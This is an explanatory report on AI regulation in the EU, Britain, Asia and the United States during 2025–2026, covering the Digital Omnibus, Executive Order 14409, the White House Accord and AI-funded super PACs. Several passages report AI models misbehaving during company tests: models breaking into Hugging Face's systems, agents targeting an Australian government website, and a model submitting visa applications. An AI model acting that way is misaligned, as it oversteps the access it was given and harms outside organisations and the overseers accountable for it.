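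The most persuasive reason for delay was that the Act's technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce its rules. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, into technical specifications. A company that follows these harmonised standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. In the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators wrote that the delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

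A supporter of the Act can accept this argument about compliance costs, because a company that has to guess what a rule means may pay for the wrong tests, or pay twice. The argument supports finishing the standards, but it gives no reason to think the duties themselves are excessive. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm commentary, made a similar point, calling the proposal "calibration, not capitulation".

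### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

Parliament approved the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 16, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on July 27.

| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
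| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, December 2, 2026 for older ones |
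| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around. They also remove an incentive for businesses, which supply many of the experts who draft standards, to gain time by drafting slowly.

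The postponement will matter even after December 2027, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, and each month of delay adds to their number. A company could launch a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changed the design. Frequent updates will probably bring many systems under the rules anyway, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

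Legislators also reduced some duties permanently. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Medium-sized firms get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines. AI in machinery leaves the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

The two new bans, by contrast, make the rules stricter. One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks the law by offering a tool made for either purpose, or by offering an ordinary image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material. The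 Commission had not proposed these bans. Legislators added them to a measure meant to simplify the rules.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more power over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. A company such as Google or OpenAI will therefore deal mainly with one regulator instead of 27. This addresses the patchwork complaint without removing any rules, something American supporters of preemption have found much harder to achieve.

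The duties on frontier developers kept their original timetable. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that fails to test a model with systemic risk or to report a serious incident, although models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned businesses against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause.

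### What the Commission expected to save

The Commission advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). That figure covers the whole digital package, including changes to cookie banners and data sharing. For the AI amendments alone, the staff document estimated €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year:

| Proposed change | Estimated yearly saving |
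|---|---|
| Ending companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million |
| Delaying high-risk rules until standards are ready | €68–204 million |
| Moving some supervision to the AI Office | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for medium-sized firms | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration for systems exempt from the high-risk rules | €0.15 million |

More than half of the total comes from the literacy duty, and this figure is little more than a guess. Officials assumed that each of the 222,750 companies that use AI and have ten or more employees spends up to €1,000 a year on the duty beyond the training it would provide anyway. Legislators then kept a softer version of the duty, so companies will save only part of this. Without the literacy figure, the range falls to about €74–210 million.

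The estimate of savings from the delay starts from the Commission's older forecast that the high-risk rules would cost €200–600 million a year, including checks. Officials added 34 percent for the extra cost of complying without standards, based on a survey of companies that had joined a voluntary compliance scheme. But 40 percent of respondents gave no figure, and the average comes to 34 percent if they are counted as expecting no increase. Averaging only the companies that answered gives about 57 percent, which raises the saving to roughly €113–340 million. The sample was small and hardly representative, so the higher figure isn't reliable either.

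The savings from the delay also end once the standards arrive. Even the upper end of the older forecast, €600 million a year, is about a tenth of the yearly cost implied by Mueller's €31 billion. The Commission's figures therefore support waiting for standards, but not the claim that the Act was about to cripple European AI.

### The objections from rights groups

More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions, including the network European Digital Rights, opposed the digital package in November 2025 as a serious retreat from digital rights. Much of their criticism concerned proposed changes to privacy law, which are in a separate bill. On AI, they objected that people would wait longer for protection against high-risk systems.

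The Commission's staff conceded that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights. They considered this proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely expensive. But they estimated the cost of the paperwork and not the cost of the harm that would continue for another 16 months, so readers can't compare the two. Some of that harm is already illegal under discrimination and privacy law, but victims who don't know that an algorithm rejected them are unlikely to sue. The Act would also require tests for such harm before anyone is hurt.

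*A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a parliamentary committee, distinguished administrative simplification from changes that weaken safeguards. Legislators accepted several objections to changes of the second kind. The Commission had wanted to abolish public registration for systems that their developers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept the requirement but shortened the form. Taylor Wessing reported that the EU's data protection authorities had worried that the AI Office might interfere with independent supervision of the EU's own institutions. The final text excludes those institutions from the office's new powers.

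### Has the Act driven investment away?

The high-risk duties have not begun, so researchers can't yet measure the effect of complying with them. They can look for signs that investors or companies acted in anticipation, but this is hard to do with the available figures.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that AI venture capital in the EU's 27 member states had not rebounded above its 2021 level. This does not prove that the AI Act did damage, although the Act's opponents could cite it as proof. A worldwide venture boom peaked in 2021, and the paper did not test the Act's effect. A few deals also dominate the data. IT infrastructure received 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from a single combination of investor and country. Within the EU, infrastructure's share was 27.8 percent. One large investment can therefore hide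 a fall in funding for hundreds of start-ups, or make a healthy market look weak when it goes elsewhere.

A supporter of the Act could cite the same paper's AI hiring index, whose median across 27 countries rose from −4.32 in 2023 to 6.80 in 2024, the year the EU adopted the Act, and to 7.96 in 2025. But the release of ChatGPT had changed demand for AI workers everywhere, and part of the rise was a recovery from earlier losses, so the figures don't show that the Act was harmless.

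The postponement may allow a better test. Economists could compare funding for European start-ups that sell hiring, credit or education tools with funding for start-ups whose products the Act barely regulates, before and after the Commission proposed the delay. If the high-risk rules had been deterring investors, funding for the first group should have improved relative to the second. Jin, Leccese and colleagues used a similar comparison between industries to study the GDPR.

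Delayed products are easier to find than lost investment, but the best-known cases involve laws other than the AI Act. Apple blamed EU competition rules when it held back AI features from European iPhones in 2024. Meta's AI assistant arrived late in Europe after a dispute with the Irish privacy regulator. Both cases are evidence that European regulation can delay AI products, but repealing the AI Act would not have prevented either delay.

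### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a line quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The government repeated the promise more vaguely in the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws. People expected a draft bill by the end of that year. According to *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece from March 2026, the government had by then produced neither a bill nor a consultation.

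A law covering a handful of companies would not directly burden British start-ups, so concern for small firms can't explain much of the delay. Ministers wanted Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and they may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that in December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians urged Prime Minister Keir Starmer to resist American pressure and adopt binding rules.

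Britain instead relied on developers voluntarily letting its AI Security Institute test models before release. In IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that binding rules remained possible if this arrangement stopped working. It did stop working for a time that year, because the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from American frontier models. Testing had resumed by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could not easily have forced an American company to defy its own government, but it could have made testing a condition of selling the model in Britain. The risk of losing British sales would have given both the company and Washington a reason to allow testing.

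Pressure for legislation grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during security tests. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities. The government did not back the bill, and bills without its support rarely become law.

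In October Narayan announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. They would deal with reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and "no obligation on AI developers". The reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

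Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, took a more urgent tone on November 30. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks. California already requires quick incident reporting, and Illinois will require independent checks from 2028. Britain requires neither, which will make it harder for Burnham to persuade other governments to require them.

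### Japan, South Korea, India and China

Some researchers expected the EU's rules to spread, because a company that has to follow them in a large market may find it simplest to follow them everywhere. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes this "Brussels effect". Asian governments have borrowed some of the AI Act's ideas but not its large fines.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law mostly promotes research and adoption. It set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate misuse and give advice, but the Act contains no fines. It therefore places almost no compliance cost on developers. If a developer ignores the advice, Japan has to rely on older laws and on the company's concern for its reputation.

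South Korea came closer to the European model. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI and to manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer could afford this, so enforcement will depend mostly on official orders and publicity. The grace period helps small companies more, by giving them time to learn the rules without risking a fine.

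India briefly tried something much stricter. On March 1, 2024, its technology ministry told online platforms to get government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to the public. Start-up founders and investors protested, and on March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement. The excessive regulation argument was persuasive on its merits here, because the ministry had not defined "unreliable" and every language model makes mistakes, so officials could have blocked almost any product. In guidelines published in November 2025, before India hosted the New Delhi summit, the government decided against a separate AI law for the time being and favored existing laws and voluntary measures. It has since made some rules binding, including a requirement to label AI-generated content.

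China regulates AI more heavily than Americans who make the race argument suggest. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content with hidden data in the file and, in many cases, a visible label. Both requirements are binding, and the first can delay a launch, as it did for Baidu. Chinese developers nevertheless stayed within about four to nine months of the leading American models.

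Someone who favors fewer rules could answer that China might have fully caught up without them. The comparison with frontier safety laws is also imperfect because Chinese assessments focus heavily on politically forbidden content, which has little to do with whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Companies can also train models, or use them internally, without completing the filing required for public services. China's experience is therefore little evidence of how much a strict test for catastrophic risk would burden developers.

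## April to December 2026: Washington returns to safety testing without making it compulsory

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Six weeks earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

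Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The company was also discussing the model with American officials. It said such abilities gave the United States and its allies another reason to keep a decisive lead in AI, and so used the race argument to support caution.

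Mythos threatened banks, power companies and the government's own computers, which made it hard for the White House to treat AI safety as a foreign concern. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials watched its expansion less closely. Anthropic had disclosed the danger early and faced tighter control than a rival with a similar product, which gives the next company a reason to disclose less.

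### The order Trump refused to sign

Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing, up to 90 days before release. They disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to keep the job, but the intelligence agencies wanted to do it themselves. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the FDA's drug approval process, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him on social media.

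On May 21 Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, while some of the invited executives were still on their way. He told reporters that the order might hinder America's lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March but kept his influence.

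Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The second objection is weaker, because Biden imposed a compulsory reporting duty in 2023, before the government had a voluntary program for testing models ahead of release. Refusing to create such a program therefore offers little protection against a future president. The first objection depends on how the government treats a company that refuses testing, and the events of June gave it some support.

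Other critics had more practical questions. One industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, and whether companies could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days. The second concern was reasonable, since the administration blocked foreign testers from American frontier models for part of 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favored the testing. More than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted him to go further and require approval before models were released. Vance had told governments to ask who would benefit from a rule when large companies request it. This review would have applied first to the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

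### What changed between May and June

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

| | Biden's 2023 order | May 2026 draft | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What the developer provides | Safety test results and training plans | Access to the model | Access to the model |
| Length of government access | None | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
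| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

The June order explicitly bars any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft had the same bar, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* pointed out, so it was not a concession to Sacks. The main change was the shorter window, which Sacks called "a game changer" that would let developers take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

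Sacks added that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, and not to routine updates. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has no exemption for updates. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover with the help of classified tests.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. These partners are organizations that the developer and the government choose together, and they may have the model well before the public does. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that handed over its model for three days would still be within the terms.

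With an American lead of roughly four to nine months, a developer that did nothing but wait while officials tested its model would lose between a third and three quarters of that lead to a 90-day review, and between a ninth and a quarter to a 30-day review. Those are the worst cases, because a developer that ran its own final tests during the same weeks would lose less time, and perhaps none.

In exchange, officials gave up as many as 60 days of access to a model that nobody outside the company was using yet. That may matter because defensive work is slow. Anthropic allowed itself 90 days to report on what its partners had learned from Mythos. But the partners can keep looking for flaws after the government's 30 days are over, so the shorter period hurts the agencies more than it hurts defenders in general. The developer decides how long the partners have before the public gets the model.

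The order also addresses only some of the concerns about frontier models. It defines a "covered" model by its hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was no better than others at hacking would not qualify.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, complained that the administration was rehashing ideas from Biden's order after throwing them out, but he praised the decision to put the National Security Agency in charge of classified testing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was relieved that the order avoided compulsory licensing. Both men worried that officials might use the testing to put political pressure on companies.

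### When a voluntary request is hard to refuse

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and forced the company to withdraw both from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

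*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. The think tank opposes much of what Trump does, and it concedes that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It infers from the timing that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, which is plausible but hard to prove. Altman's words do show that he had wanted a full launch and that the government changed it.

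Sacks's prediction of licensing in practice partly came true, though the department used export law, not the testing program. The bar on licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what officials may do under one section of the order. GPT-5.6 was delayed only 12 days, from its limited launch to the reported clearance. The uncertainty may have hurt companies more than the delay, since they could not look up what they had to prove or how long officials might take. A statute could set criteria and a deadline and give companies a right to go to court. People who oppose any statute because they fear licensing may end up with a less predictable form of licensing.

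In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for the testing program but did not publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations asked Trump on September 9 to release it. They included consumer groups as well as the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, which usually argue for lighter regulation. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. This is the small-firm version of the excessive regulation argument, applied to a program with no compulsory rules.

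### AI agents break into other organizations' systems

In July OpenAI revealed that during its internal testing, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes the breach as autonomous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then disclosed further incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents targeted an Australian government website.

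By late September, Axios was reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure covers cases the companies were still examining, so it is not a count of successful break-ins. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

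These incidents are a small example of economists' case for regulation, because Hugging Face suffered a breach from someone else's test. OpenAI and Anthropic had come first and second in the audit of the 2023 White House commitments, so a high score on published promises did not guarantee control over the models.

The June order would not have helped much either. It gives officials access to a model shortly before the developer shares it with partners, but the Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally, before such a review would have taken place.

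In September Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both said AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Trump criticized Amodei on social media for pledging to slow his company's most advanced work. On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model because of safety concerns, the BBC reported. The next day Trump, who had once dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a hoax, invited the industry's leaders to lunch to sign a statement on safety.

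### The White House Accord

Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the name he ordered federal agencies to use for AI from that day on. Microsoft sent representatives to the lunch and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but neither company signed. Both had joined the 2023 commitments.

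The signatories set out what they call "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and access to technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
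3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

The first layer responds directly to the events of the summer and applies during training, a stage the June order does not cover. The third layer goes further than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised only to explain what part outsiders played, if any. It also marked a change for the administration. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development. Sacks had called the evaluators' assessments "pseudoscience".

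The accord's wording is cautious. The signatories "believe" that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and they write that companies "should" put the four layers in place and that it "may make sense to codify" these steps in law over time. In the last sentence, which critics of this wording sometimes leave out, the companies say they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. Nobody can enforce this promise. The accord has no penalties, and Trump himself called it "morally binding".

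Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies could "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Her colleague in Melbourne, Jeannie Paterson, thought self-regulation might bring only minimal safeguards. The accord's text supports both concerns. It names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed, so two companies could both pass audits that measured different things. None of the four layers specifies when a company should stop training a model or hold back a release, whereas the Seoul signatories had at least promised to do so above some threshold. According to the accord, the layers will give the public confidence, but the auditor's findings go to the board, and a company does not have to publish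 them.

The accord's defenders had different reasons for supporting it. Zuckerberg wrote that it should give people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", which suggests that he saw little need for a law. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". If he is right, the accord's sentence about future laws may be its most valuable, because companies that have called the four layers critical to safety will find it awkward to say later that a law requiring them would ruin the industry.

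### Deadlines for hiring, but not for finishing

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

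The task force acted sooner than that. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. By mid-October, officials were telling AI companies to report any rogue behavior and fix it immediately. Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The instruction resembles the incident reporting that California already requires by law. Eight months earlier, the White House had called a Utah bill unfixable that included incident reporting among other measures.

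The accord had no dates, so on December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for its technical controls |
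| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders can check whether each company has an auditor on January 1, which is an improvement on promises without dates. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist, and each company's standards are internal. Several of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised to use independent evaluators, so the deadline may change little for them.

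Still, if the auditors report during 2027, the accord will have produced outside audits sooner than any American law. Illinois will not require them until 2028, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. For someone who thinks dangerous models are a year or two away, a weak audit soon could be worth more than a strict one later, as long as legislators don't conclude from it that the problem is solved.

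### The two ends of the debate in Congress

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, and safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the evaluators who checked a developer would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this part "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

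Requiring a court's approval makes sense as protection against the political misuse that Warner and Jain worried about, and Anthropic had just seen officials take its models off the market without asking a judge. But it would also slow the government down. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent is hard when even the developer doesn't fully understand its model, and a model that people can download may have spread widely by the time a judge rules.

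Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to systems people already use.

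The excessive regulation argument is far stronger against this bill than against a duty to publish a safety plan. A ban would avoid the risks of advanced AI but also give up its benefits, including the medical advances that count most in Jones's model, and an American law would not stop Chinese developers. But in the same model, society should never switch on an AI that brings a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction, so someone who believes the risk is that high can accept these drawbacks and still support the ban.

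In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress would be a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. Even that would be difficult to draft, because the leading developers already use their models to speed up their own research, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of this use to allow.

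## 2025 and 2026: lobbying money, public opinion and the midterm elections

While Congress debated preemption, AI executives and investors were spending money to influence who would win seats in the next Congress. They spent it mainly through two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules and Public First wanted stricter ones, but both got most of their money from the technology industry.

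### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its supporters, according to the launch statement reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", which are two versions of the excessive regulation argument. It wanted one national framework instead of separate state laws.

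The network has an arm for each party, American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats. It also has nonprofits that campaign on issues. One of these, Build American AI, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want regulation and supporting friendly ones in both parties. After Fairshake's spending in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value. But few Americans own cryptocurrency, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan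 populist fury*, pointed out that the AI industry was trying the same method on a subject that already angered many voters.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation can be used to influence an election, but they may still help campaigns indirectly, because a gift that pays for public education can free other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI and Google (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026).

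The two networks disagree less than their campaigns suggest. Both support some safety rules and protections for children. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, in which legislators weakened the reporting duties and penalties at Governor Hochul's urging. Public First opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards, and Carson told CNBC he could accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law. They disagree more about how far those safeguards should go. Anthropic wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, while Leading the Future promised to fight rules that unduly delay AI development.

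### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, as its first major target. He was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. According to Sledge's analysis of election filings, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, of which $21.3 million, or about 42 percent, went to this contest.

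Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centers, so it is hard to call the result a victory for lighter regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an obvious interest in this account, and Public First's $15 million probably helped Bores too, but the attacks did make a little-known candidate nationally famous.

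They also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, according to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit. Conway said in October that he would not donate again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

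### What the networks spent and who won

The November totals look better for Leading the Future:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time of that count. The spending totals are also uncertain. The writer Molly White, who runs a spending tracker, found $79 million in House and Senate races, compared with the $117 million in the table. Spending on state races and issue advertising may explain some of the difference.

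Leading the Future won so often partly because it supported many candidates who were almost certain to win. According to Stan, it spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

The largest exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million by Stan's count, or $4.1 million by Bloomberg's, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost.

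Public First helped elect two candidates who had worked on state AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, defeated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans. Rutinel's victory is better evidence of the network's strength because the district was competitive. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. But Rutinel had also received $977,000 in his primary from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, so his victory can't be credited to one donor.

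### Why a win rate says little about influence

Fairshake's side won 91 percent of its races, but safe seats inflated that rate. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56 percent), where its money could have changed the result.

White also counted the competitive races in which any crypto or AI super PAC spent money. The side they backed lost nine of the 12 races called by the morning after the election. The result is weak evidence about AI money alone, because $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was crypto money in a single Ohio race. White also combined groups that want opposite rules and counted Rutinel's election as a success for the industries' money.

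Many of the advertisements did not mention AI regulation, so voters could hardly have been approving or rejecting it. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China. Winning candidates also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

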